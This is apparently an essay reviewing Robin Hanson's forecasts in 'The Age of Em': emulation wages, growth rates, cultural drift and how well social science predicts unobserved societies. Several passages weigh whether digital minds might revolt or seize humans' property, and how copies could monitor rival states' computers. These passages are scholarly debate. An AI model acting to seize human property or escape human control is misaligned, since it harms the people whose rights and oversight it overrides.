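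The same models can be used to analyse competition between states. The first case fits better than the second, because a country owns the machines on its territory or can at least tax them. If superorganisms raised a country's growth rate by 5%, its neighbours could ban them and hardly suffer within the era. If superorganisms doubled the growth rate, the country's economy would grow about 17-million-fold relative to its neighbours' in 24 months, and a ban would be ruinous for them. But fresh copies help only with short tasks, and growth may depend more on how fast factories can build computers than on how fast anyone can think.

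### Would emulations escape cultural drift?

Since 2024, Hanson has worried about nearly the opposite problem, that human cultures now face too little competition. His concern is with norms and marks of status, which people find hard to change while everyone around them keeps the old ones. Better ones spread mainly when whole cultures that have them outlast cultures that don't. He argues that cultures today change faster from within than they did centuries ago, differ less from each other and face much weaker selection, so their norms may drift away from those that would help them last. He calls this cultural drift and counts falling fertility among its consequences.

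Hanson expects selection to be much stronger among digital minds, whether they are emulations or other human-level AI. With wages near subsistence, a culture with bad norms could succumb to poverty, disease or war, as human cultures did a few centuries ago. A commenter reasonably asks why anyone in a virtual world would suffer from disease. Hanson sees no reason for digital minds' norms to change less from within than ours do. He is unsure how varied their cultures would be, because cheap travel and communication would push them towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the transition from human society differently.

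High speed would separate emulations in different cities a little. New York and Tokyo are about 11,000 kilometres apart, and a signal in optical fibre takes at least 55 milliseconds to travel between them. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, that would feel like at least 55 seconds. Conversation would be tedious, but ideas would still spread quickly, so distance would do little to keep the two cities' cultures distinct. If most emulations also lived in a few cities, there would be few cultures to select among, and a culture might fail for reasons unrelated to its norms.

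In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is more optimistic. He thinks most people oppose letting capitalism control much more of human life but would mind less if it controlled the lives of AIs or emulations. He also thinks capitalism could drive the cultural evolution of these digital minds strongly enough to end the drift. Humans might prevent this if they loved digital minds so much that they protected them from markets, as they protect each other, or feared them so much that they forced them to keep human culture. Hanson adds that enslaved minds might be unable to form separate cultures, so the drift would continue until they revolted.

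Ending cultural drift in this sense would not keep emulations' values close to ours. Hanson wants cultures to adapt to their circumstances, but a culture could be very well adapted to an emulation economy and contain little that its founders would have cared about. Another commenter objects that the obvious adaptation would be to exclude humans altogether. Hanson accepts much of this, saying we should let digital minds change their values about as much, and in much the same ways, as humans would have changed theirs if digital minds had never existed, even if the changes happen sooner.

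Some groups might resist both kinds of change. Hanson forecasts that insular, fertile human groups such as the Amish will eventually replace the mainstream. A reader commenting on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts this, partly because such groups may rediscover liberal values as they grow. Unlike the Amish, an emulated sect could guard against this by saving a copy of its most faithful member and restarting everyone from that copy.

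### Shaping the first emulations

Shulman thinks the same technique could help control competition. Two states that distrust each other could inspect each other's computers with joint teams of copies from both ruling clans. The teams would send only short, public messages, and their operators would regularly reset them so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Agreements like this could eventually join many superorganisms into one world authority. It might have a monitor for every resident, which would be enough to enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

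What such an authority enforced would depend on the values of the clans that built it, and competition might already have made those values quite inhuman. Shulman therefore suggests shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that the emulations that later dominate start from kinder values. There might be plenty of time for this. Salamon points out that a project with a four-year lead over its rivals would have four thousand subjective years if its emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans.

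Whether the effort would last depends on the conditions that determine whether replacement is slow or sudden. Kind founders who owned a good share of the first computers could keep their values through the whole era, even if kindness reduced their output by 5%, but those who lived on wages might be gone within days. A clan that preserves its character by resetting to a saved version also preserves any mistake in that version. If the builders had saved the copy of Anna that doesn't much care about her children, a thousand years of resets would leave her indifference unchanged.

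## Which predictions depend on emulations being like us, and which do not?

A forecaster has to know what Anna's builders saved to predict how a copy of her would treat her children after a thousand years of resets, but doesn't need to know anything about Anna to predict how much heat her computer would give off. Hanson writes about cooling pipes and religion in the same tone, so readers can easily miss how differently he supports his forecasts about each. The table sorts some of the forecasts in Hanson's chapter summaries by their main assumptions.

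| Main assumption | Examples | What could upset the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and the cost of computing | Cooling pipes fill about half of a city's volume. Emulations at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 km of each other to meet easily in virtual reality. | Different hardware |
| Competition among workers and firms that have to support themselves | Pay falls close to running costs. Inefficient firms disappear sooner. Few humans can earn wages. | Limits on copying, or other protection from competition |
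| Traits that nearly all humans share | Minds become inflexible with experience, so workers retire within a few subjective centuries. Friendship and romance continue. | Tweaks, or very unusual founders |
| Patterns found in some human societies | Most emulations are religious and hold farmer-like values. Work teams under stress swear and tease each other. | A change in whatever caused the pattern |

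Some forecasts need more than one of these assumptions. For example, a conversation between emulations running at a thousand times human speed would feel normal if they were 15 kilometres apart. Light travels that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second, slightly less than people usually take to react. This forecast depends on human reaction time as well as the speed of light, so if engineers halved the reaction time, the distance would have to halve too.

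Hanson's forecast of a few huge cities also assumes that emulations must interact often. Caplan asked why virtual beings would live close together. Hanson replied that fast emulations would notice delays even across a city, and that perhaps 20% would do physical work. This is convincing for managers who spend their days in meetings, but a spur that spends an hour working alone on a contract could do so on any continent.

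In *Hanson's Predictions*, his five-page audit of the book, Caplan accepted several forecasts that rely on competition. He agreed that firms could quickly displace their rivals by copying whole productive teams, and that few humans could earn wages in competition with emulations. He even thought robot-like workers would strengthen Hanson's case for faster growth. Much of what he rejected concerned clans, identity and personality.

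### Why pay would fall towards running costs

Suppose an emulated accountant earns $40 per subjective hour, and her hardware, energy and services cost $4. Another copy of her would earn $36 an hour more than it costs to run, whether the profit goes to an investor, her clan or the copy itself. People will therefore keep making copies. Each new copy has to do slightly less valuable work than the last, so pay falls until it reaches $4 and copying is no longer worthwhile.

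The size of the workforce by then depends on how strongly employers respond to lower pay, which economists call the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that employers buy about 2% more hours when pay falls by 1%. If it stays at 2, employers buy 10², or 100, times as many hours when pay falls tenfold, so the workforce must grow a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings. Pay falls to $16, which is four times running costs and the top of Hanson's range, after only 2.6 doublings.

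Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar argument about any technology that can do all human work. He uses a standard model in which an economy's output is Y = ALᵃKᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. A worker's pay equals the extra output she adds, aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. If a and b are both one half and capital stays fixed, pay is inversely proportional to the square root of the workforce, so a hundredfold increase in workers again cuts pay from $40 to $4.

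But if capital also grows a hundredfold, pay stays at $40, so that fall requires the workforce to grow a hundred times more than the equipment it works with. Barnett thinks labour could outgrow capital for a while, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be very hard. Better technology could still keep pay up for many years. He expects pay to fall in the long run, when innovation slows and land and energy become the limits.

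Emulations could be poor well before that. While computers are scarce and plenty of copies are willing to run on them, employers who get $40 of work an hour from each computer will compete to rent them, perhaps for as much as $38 an hour. The worker's pay then just covers a much higher running cost. Competition closes the gap between pay and running cost by lowering pay or raising rents, and either way the worker is equally poor unless she owns her computer.

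### How many emulations have to be willing?

Hanson argued in 1994 that even a few lawyers willing to be copied would drive down lawyers' pay, as long as there were enough of them that they couldn't conspire to keep wages high. But even a single clan with no rivals would cut its price a lot. The table uses the same costs and demand as before.

| Pay per hour | Hours employers buy, compared with hours at $40 | Clan's total profit, per hour sold at $40 |
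|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1 | $36 |
| $16 | 6.25 | $75 |
| $8 | 25 | $100 |
| $5 | 64 | $64 |
| $4 | 100 | $0 |

The clan earns most by charging $8, twice its running costs of $4. A second clan of equal ability could win the work by charging $7.50, and the two would then undercut each other towards $4 unless they agreed not to.

The wage forecast depends on the least demanding workers who can do the job, while a forecast about typical emulations depends on what most of them are like. Suppose 10,000 people are good enough accountants to found a clan, and one in a thousand of them would let their copies work for only what it costs to run them. On average there would be ten willing founders, and the chance of fewer than two is about 0.05%. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain that pay will fall without knowing who the willing founders are.

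Now suppose 60% of people are religious, faith has nothing to do with willingness, and the ten clans end up equally large. The chance that most emulated accountants are religious is then only 63%. To predict much better than that, the forecaster would have to find out who the founders are and what they believe.

Caplan and Hanson disagree about nearly every aspect of an emulation's character. But Caplan writes on Econlib that the two agreed in a conversation that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist.

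### Did human pay ever behave like this?

Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it uses up any gain in living standards. If this was true of the past, better technology should have increased population but not income per person. In 2011, Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used an earlier start in farming as a guide to better technology. Countries that started farming earlier or had more productive land had denser populations, but their income per person was not detectably higher.

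This fits Malthus well, but the data are poor. Timothy Guinnane argued in 2023 that nobody knows the population of most countries that far back, and that the standard figures, which Ashraf and Galor used, are often little more than guesses. The income figures may be worse, because Angus Maddison, who compiled them, often assumed that early societies lived near subsistence, which is part of what the test was meant to check.

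English wages, which are much better documented, could stay high for a long time. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the population in 1348–49, and labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the next century. In 2025 Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated that the Malthusian pressure on English wages was weak enough for them to depart from subsistence for long periods even before the Industrial Revolution.

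Human populations respond slowly because children take many years to grow up. People in north-western Europe also married late, and many never married, which kept births down. A group that rejected such customs could not quickly outnumber everyone else. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. At such rates a population doubles about every 17 years, so a thousand people would need nearly 400 years to reach eight billion. A thousand willing emulations could reach that number in 23 months if factories doubled the hardware every month. Restraint by the majority can therefore keep human wages up for centuries but would do very little to keep up the wages of emulations.

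### Could laws limit copying?

A government could stop the fall in wages by restricting copies. In the example, if it let the workforce grow only fourfold, employers would still pay $20 for an hour of work, which is $16 more than the running cost. Who receives that $16 depends on who owns the permits to exist. If each copy owns its permit, emulations will live well, but if firms own the permits, they can hire whichever clan accepts the least, and pay falls back to about $4.

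Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent pay from falling, but says this would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. In 1994 he argued that without agreement between countries, a ban would only delay uploads until some country allowed them. People would also be tempted to cheat, because a secret copy whose work sold for $20 an hour and cost $4 would make a profit of $16. If secret copies doubled the workforce, the price of an hour's work would fall to about $14.

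The wage forecast therefore depends more on human politics than on how emulations think. Hanson expected that voters who already object to competition from foreign workers would react even more strongly to "machine-people". That is a reason to doubt his assumption of light regulation, at least in countries where humans still vote on the question.

### Could the economy double every month?

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double every month or so, mainly because factories could make workers as well as machines. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes from his book, he estimates that machine shops and factories today take one to three months to make as much machinery as they contain. The economy can't double that fast now because the human population takes decades to double. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson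 applies the same argument to human-level AI of any kind.

He also argues from history. Economic growth sped up enormously when foragers became farmers and again when industry arrived, and another jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim" in his review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He objects that real economies contain hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning, scarce resources and any crucial task that emulations do badly and humans would have to do at their usual pace. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. He gives the historical pattern no weight.

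Hanson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry. In his summary of the debate, he says growth rates have twice jumped more than fiftyfold in less than one previous doubling time. He thinks bottlenecks might delay the start of the era but would not last, since a city or nation that removed them might quickly dominate the world. In a reply to Hanson, Caplan says that monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and that Hanson applies growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. Caplan predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would side with him.

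How fast an emulation economy could grow depends heavily on its slowest steps. Suppose the present 15-year doubling time is a chain of steps, and 5% of it goes on things nobody can speed up, such as waiting for permits or for concrete to set. Even if emulations did everything else instantly, the economy would take nine months to double. For it to double in a month, these steps could take up no more than 1/180 of the present time, so Hanson's one-month figure looks fragile. But Caplan also says on Econlib that the economy will never double even in a year. His claim is safe only if these steps take up at least a fifteenth of the present time, and he doesn't try to measure them.

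Energy would limit growth more as the economy expanded. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses. If energy use kept pace with output, it would reach that level after about 13 doublings, whereas two years of monthly doubling would mean 24. Hanson expects emulations to use hardware that needs far less energy, and a commenter on his blog suggests that emulations could surround the sun with solar cells within about two years. Without at least one of these developments, monthly doubling could not last much more than a year.

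Slower growth would make forecasts about emulations' character less reliable. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, partly because past eras suggest that it will end after a limited number of doublings. If each doubling took nine months, 24 doublings would take 18 years, or 18,000 subjective years for emulations running at a thousand times human speed. Their values would have much more time to change, even if his predictions about wages and cities still held.

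### Would emulations let humans keep their property?

Humans own everything the emulation economy would grow from, so Hanson expects them to live on their investments. How well they live depends on the growth rate. In a year, $1,000 becomes about $4 million if it doubles every month, but only about $2,500 if it doubles every nine months, which is not enough to support someone who has just lost her job. Hanson expects humans with no assets to starve unless charity or a government helps them.

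Hanson hopes that emulations would leave humans' property alone. Taking it would endanger the laws and markets that emulations rely on, and many of them would know humans personally. Retired emulations would also run slowly and live on savings, so laws that protect humans would protect them too. In 1994 he compared the danger to a revolt by short people. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends, and someone might decide to kill the blond people next week. He warned against segregating emulations or treating them as property, because slaves and isolated groups do revolt.

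Part of this argument depends only on emulations being self-interested. An emulation that cared nothing for humans might still defend humans' shares if it owned shares itself. But emulations working for subsistence pay may own very little, and would respect human property mainly because they thought they should or feared punishment.

Caplan put the chance that emulations would seize humans' property within a year at 40%. This implies about 100 generations with a 0.5% risk in each, since the chance of no seizure would then be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan fairly complained that this doesn't show what is wrong with the calculation.

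A hundred generations is a high estimate. At a thousand times human speed, a year contains 40 generations of 25 subjective years each, which lowers the risk to 18% for one year and 33% for two. These risks are still high, but it is doubtful that every generation faces the same risk. If humans own 90% of all wealth, taking it would make emulations ten times richer. Once the human share has fallen to 1%, taking it would make them only about 1% richer and could still damage everyone's property rights. The danger might therefore be greatest at the start. Caplan thinks it would grow, because within a few generations emulations would see themselves as a separate people.

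Humans have treated rich, idle landowners in very different ways, so we can't predict how emulations would treat them just from knowing that emulations are like us. Henry VIII seized the property of the English monasteries between 1536 and 1541, though some had held their land for centuries. Oxford colleges have kept some of their estates for more than 700 years.

A few willing copies can drive down pay because each can act alone, but seizing humanity's property would take a group strong enough to defeat the courts, the police and every clan that benefits from order. Predicting whether such a group will form requires knowing what the most powerful clans value and how much the others would tolerate.

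### What if other AI is cheaper?

All of Hanson's forecasts about emulated workers assume that employers have no cheaper alternative. His assumption that other AI will still be less than halfway to human level rests largely on an informal poll, in which he asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come in that time. In a talk, Hanson says they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

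Slate Star Codex objected in 2016 that this informal poll ignored surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years. Hanson also didn't ask any neuroscientists when brain emulation would be ready. Bergal (2019) reports that he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Later, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, his median estimate was about 2150, and he thought emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

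As of October 2026, AI systems not copied from a brain write software, draft contracts and answer customers. People can still argue about what "halfway" means, since these systems remain unreliable at some work that people do well. But Hanson's assumption is about the day emulations arrive, which is probably decades away. It would hold only if progress in other AI slowed drastically and stayed slow.

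Hanson prefers to measure AI progress by how much the world pays for AI compared with human workers, and by that measure humans are still far ahead. But this measure can badly understate what AI can do, because competition can push the price of AI's work far below its value, just as it would push down emulations' wages and leave them poor. If a program does $40 of work and competition lowers its price to 4 cents, the measure counts only 4 cents.

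Computing requirements may also favour other AI. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that one emulation at human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. At the middle figure of 20,000 per emulation, all the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. The estimate is rough, and the author worked on the text with an AI model.

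If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, such an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run, a thousand times the accountant's original pay. Lowering the cost to $4 an hour would take about 13 doublings in computing power per dollar, or 33 years if each doubling takes two and a half years. The true cost could be very different. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite the 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. At the bottom of that range, roughly one modern AI chip would be enough.

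Suppose the cost of running an emulation falls to $4 an hour, but other software can do an accountant's hour of work for 50 cents. No employer will pay an emulation more than 50 cents for that work, so it loses $3.50 every hour, however hard it works. Emulations could then exist only if they had savings or if someone else wanted to pay for them.

Hanson's forecasts about competition would mostly still hold, but they would apply to the other software. Its owners would keep adding copies until the price of its work fell close to the cost of running it. Few humans could then earn wages, the economy might grow very fast, and the computers would still need cooling. Forecasts about workers' friendships, faith and retirement would no longer describe most of the workforce. Caplan would see less of a change, because he expects employers to choose people so robot-like that their emulations would differ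 only modestly from other AI.

Some customers might still pay extra for an emulation because it was once a person. They might want a counsellor who remembers having parents, or a priest who has been afraid of dying. Copying would lower pay in these jobs too, but employers would have a reason to preserve traits that an accounting firm could ignore. A family hiring a copy of Anna as a nanny might test whether the copy still loved Anna's children.

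## How well does social science predict societies it has not observed?

Hanson had to describe the nanny's society without having seen anything like it, whereas the family could test the nanny herself before hiring her. In a review of *The Age of Em*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) points out that all our evidence about human societies comes from the past, so theorising about the future can look like playing tennis without a net. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that theory drawn from past data is all anyone has to go on. But if those theories predict humans badly, his forecast could fail even if every emulation behaved exactly like a human.

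### How differently the same brains behave

In the ultimatum game, one player receives some money and offers part of it to another. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would accept any offer, so the first player would offer as little as possible. University students typically offer 40 to 50%, and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. By the early 1990s, economists had found much the same in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. They would probably have predicted that people in the Amazon would offer about 45%.

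Field researchers ran the game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues 2005, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*). The players were anonymous to each other and played once, usually for at least a day's wages.

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
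| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |

Whale hunters in the Indonesian village of Lamalera offered even more, nearly 60% on average. The Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. In their society, accepting a large gift puts you in the giver's debt, so a generous offer from a stranger may not be welcome. The Quichua live among the Achuar and often marry them, and the researchers paired players from the two groups at random. Yet the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua only 25%.

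Henrich and colleagues could partly explain the pattern afterwards. People made larger offers in societies with more trade, bigger settlements and more political organisation, and where they gained more from working with non-relatives. Two indices based on these features accounted for 47% of the variation between groups. A city of emulations would presumably rank at the top of both, and the fitted equation then predicts an average offer of 53%. But the equation predicts 34% for the Machiguenga, who offered 26%, even though the fit included their data. It also does not predict that anyone would turn down a generous offer.

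Hanson often predicts how emulations would behave from their personal traits. For instance, he argues that they would be peaceful because most of them would be old. In these games, players' age, sex, wealth and schooling rarely predicted how they played. The group they belonged to was a better predictor, but it still accounted for only about 12% of the variation between individual offers.

Most of psychology rests on a much narrower range of people. In 2008 Jeffrey Arnett found that 96% of the participants in studies in six leading American journals came from Western industrialised countries. Two years later, Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that such people are often outliers, even in visual perception. Americans usually judge a line with outward-splayed fins at its ends to be longer than an equal line with arrowheads, but San foragers in the Kalahari hardly see a difference.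 The narrow sample matters less for predicting the first emulations if the people scanned are professionals from rich countries, but more for predicting their later society, because the San and the Americans have the same kind of brain and differ in their surroundings.

### Can experts predict the next year?

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested experts over a much shorter period. In spring 2020, 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and predicted their monthly values for a year. The organisers compared these forecasts with the average guesses of 802 members of the public and with three mechanical rules: repeat the past average, let the last value drift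 at random, or extend a linear trend.

The researchers did significantly better than the public on four of the 12 measures, and beat all three rules on only one. In a second round six months later, with 120 teams, the researchers beat all three rules on five measures. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners again, and the teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

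About half the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling the data. In the first round, their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's. This is worrying for Hanson's predictions, because he has no data on emulations to model. But among the teams that did use statistical models, those with simpler ones were more accurate. Hanson told Fitch that he uses only the most basic results from each field, which the tournament suggests is wise.

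PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023) describes a related project by Igor Grossmann, one of the tournament's organisers, and his colleagues. In spring 2020, they asked 717 behavioural scientists which way various aspects of American life would change, and the predictions were about as accurate as guessing. Six months later, the researchers asked scientists how the same things *had* changed, and the answers were no more accurate.

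These tests may be unfair to Hanson, since a pandemic had just begun and most of the changes were small. A doctor may not know whether a patient will gain or lose a kilogram by March, but she can be sure he will lose weight if he eats half as much. Hanson's main forecasts are more like the second prediction, because he predicts the effects of one very large change.

Experts do better at predicting how people respond to a specific change. In 2018 Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published 208 academics' forecasts of how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasters. Hanson wrote his book alone, but he mostly applies theories he believes are standard in their fields, which may give him some of the benefit of averaging.

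Predicting what will happen to particular people is much harder. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction, for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. A simple model with four variables did almost as well, and the teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

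Social scientists usually reply that they predict groups, in which errors about individuals cancel out. If a forecaster is typically wrong by 5 points about each of 10,000 people, and her errors are independent, she will typically be wrong by only 0.05 points about their average. But if the 10,000 people are all copies of one person, she makes the same error about each of them and is still typically wrong by 5 points about the average. So our inability to predict individuals is more of a problem for Hanson than for someone forecasting a human society of the same size.

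Some newer methods predict individual choices better. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than almost all the specialised psychological models tested against it, and still did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure. A model like this might help predict how an emulated accountant would handle an unfamiliar gamble, but none of the people in its data had faced anything like their own scheduled deletion.

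### A century ahead

Hanson defends long-range forecasting partly by pointing to its record. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he cites a study of a thousand technology forecasts, which were significantly more accurate than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. He also cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. According to a later assessment, its forecasts were correct for 80% of computer and communication technologies and 50% of others. His longest example is an article from 1900 in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later.

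Alexander replies that everyone except Watkins looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and mostly predicted simple quantities. He checked Watkins's 28 predictions and judged only eight to be "even somewhat correct". Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures around the world, but he also expected people to exterminate all insects, grow peas as large as beets and drop the letters C, X and Q from English.

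A score like this depends on who does the scoring. In 2012 a BBC article credited Watkins with ten successes, including bigger fruit, while Alexander counted Watkins's prediction of strawberries as large as apples as a failure. How impressive the score is also depends on how surprising each prediction was. Eight correct predictions out of 28 would be impressive only if an informed guesser in 1900 would have got far fewer, such as two.

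The record also mostly concerns predictions of which machines people would have, while Hanson assumes the machine and predicts how people would live with it. A better comparison is John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a century, and that people might work 15 hours a week. Incomes per person in Britain and the United States have already risen by amounts within that range, but Keynes misjudged what people would do with the money, and full-time workers still work more than 30 hours a week.

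Alexander thinks Watkins's mistake about spelling is especially relevant. Watkins expected English to lose letters it didn't need, and Hanson often expects emulations to adopt institutions because they are efficient, such as betting markets that guide government decisions. Hanson can reply that competition among emulations would be much stronger. People don't go bankrupt for using unnecessary letters, but an emulation firm might if it makes slightly worse decisions than its rivals. This is a good answer for firms but a much weaker one for cities and governments, which can survive for a long time with inefficient rules.

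### How confident is Hanson?

Hanson's claim is fairly modest. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. If the analysis would be useless when the assumptions fail, these numbers suggest that he gives the assumptions about a one in three chance of holding, though he may be more optimistic because both numbers are minimums. It is also hard to say what counts as useful. A forecast that pay falls to twice running costs would be useful to an investor even if pay fell only to three times running costs.

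We can learn very little from the odds of under one in a thousand for a completely accurate forecast, because the book makes hundreds of predictions. If 300 independent predictions were each 97% likely, the chance of all of them coming true would be only about one in 9,000.

It matters more whether the predictions depend on each other. Take the forecast that most emulations would hold farmer-like values. For Hanson's reasons to work, five things have to be true:

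1. Pay falls close to running costs.
2. Low pay changes the values of adults who grew up in comfort.
3. It makes them more like farmers, and doesn't just make them work longer.
4. Employers keep workers running long enough to change, instead of restarting them from old copies.
5. Nobody alters the workers in a way that prevents the change.

If each of the five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. The forecast could still come true for other reasons, for example if employers mostly scanned people who already had such values.

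Five separate forecasts at 80% each are much safer if they can fail independently. On average four will be right, and there is a 94% chance that at least three will be. If all five depend on one premise that is 80% likely, four will still be right on average, but there is a 20% chance that all five will be wrong. Caplan thinks the book is in roughly this position because so many of its details depend on whom employers would copy.

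Hanson disagrees, and lists forecasts that he thinks would hardly change if emulations were more robot-like, including low wages, limits on city size, and training one worker and then copying that worker many times. He asks critics to score all his forecasts and take the average. Since he makes hundreds, a critic could easily find a few bad ones and give readers the wrong impression.

This request is reasonable, but the standard Hanson wants critics to use doesn't test whether his forecasts are accurate. He asks them to judge whether each forecast follows from widely accepted academic theory, given his assumptions, and treats whether they believe it as a separate question. An economist who predicted in 1995 that the Machiguenga would offer 45% would have scored well by that standard despite being wrong. A critic could agree that Hanson applied the theories correctly and still doubt most of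 the results.

### What happens when the rules change?

Even a reliable pattern can disappear when people face new rules. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. But people came to expect the inflation and raised their wage demands and prices in advance, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. In 1976 Robert Lucas made a general argument, now called the Lucas critique, that a statistical relationship reflects decisions people made under one policy. It may not hold under a new policy that gives them a reason to decide differently.

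Holidays are an example of how this applies to emulations. Suppose people who take five weeks off each year get 3% more done per working day than people who take two. We might predict that employers would give emulations holidays too, if the gain made up for the lost time. But as Slate Star Codex points out, a firm that starts all its workers from one rested copy has to pay for only one holiday. Holidays still make people work better, but we can no longer tell how well people work from the number of holidays.

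Hanson's predictions are especially vulnerable to this problem when he doesn't know why people do something. He told Fitch that he assumes such practices will continue in their most straightforward form, so if people swear now, emulations will swear too. This assumption is sensible if the unknown cause is in human brains, but riskier if it is something that copying removes, such as the need to raise children or the inability to be in two places at once.

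Lucas proposed building forecasts on things that stay the same when the rules change, mainly what people want and what technology allows them to do. But what emulations want may change too, since employers can select for it or alter it. Some economists also doubt that Lucas's critique matters much in practice. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the evidence and found few cases where a relationship had broken down for the reason Lucas gave. However, that evidence came from policies such as changes in interest rates, which are much smaller changes than the ability to copy workers.

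### Theories that should travel well

Theories that depend least on what people want are the safest to apply to unobserved societies. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues had students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo play two games. One was the ultimatum game, in which players usually offered close to half the money. In the other, nine buyers bid for an item worth the same to all of them, and the seller could accept or refuse the highest bid. Within a few rounds, the seller was getting nearly all the money in all four cities.

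The players of the second game were probably as fair-minded as those of the first, but a buyer who offered an even split because it seemed fair lost to someone who bid more. An emulation that insists on a fair wage would likewise lose the job if a thousand equally good workers would do it for less. If only one clan can do the job, the situation is more like the ultimatum game, and the clan's idea of fairness matters.

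Markets can work fairly well without sensible traders. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated markets in which programs bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured almost as much of the possible gains from trade as human traders did. The tendency of buyers to switch to cheaper goods also appears in other species. John Kagel and colleagues had rats press one lever for root beer and another for a different soft drink. When the researchers changed how much drink the rats got for each press, the rats drank more of the one that now gave more per press.

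Economics has also worked in some unusual human societies. R. A. Radford, a British economist who spent part of the Second World War in prison camps, described in 1945 how the prisoners traded the contents of their Red Cross parcels. They used cigarettes as money. Prices rose when new cigarettes arrived and fell as people smoked them. This would not have surprised an economist who had never seen a prison camp, but she could not have predicted from theory which friendships the prisoners would form or what they would find funny.

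These examples support Hanson's forecasts about prices and wages, provided many emulations can compete and nobody can stop them, but not his forecasts about family life or faith. The theories behind those forecasts depend on the details of how people live.

### Experiments on copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2021 essay series that "digital people" could transform social science. He thinks the field has progressed slowly largely because researchers can rarely run proper experiments on people's lives. They can't give someone a second life with a different job, or rerun a country's history under another constitution. With emulations, they could start two copies from the same saved state and change one thing for one of them.

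This would deal with several of the problems above. Researchers could find out how Ben responds to poverty by making some of his copies poor. They could also scan a town of 1,000 people and run 40 copies of it for ten subjective years, giving half of the towns a guaranteed income. This would cost about $3.5 billion at $1 per subjective hour and take less than four days at a thousand times human speed, and the researchers would have 40,000 people to look after when it ended. They could see whether the guarantee changed people's faith or their attitude to hierarchy, without having to separate its effects from those of a country's schools and history.

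Ordinary records of what other copies did would also help with prediction. Alexander imagines a copy of Elon Musk who is thinking of asking out a copy of Taylor Swift. The Musk copy looks up earlier attempts by other copies and finds that the answer was yes 87.35% of the time. The researchers who tried to predict children's grades had no such records, because no other child had already lived the same life.

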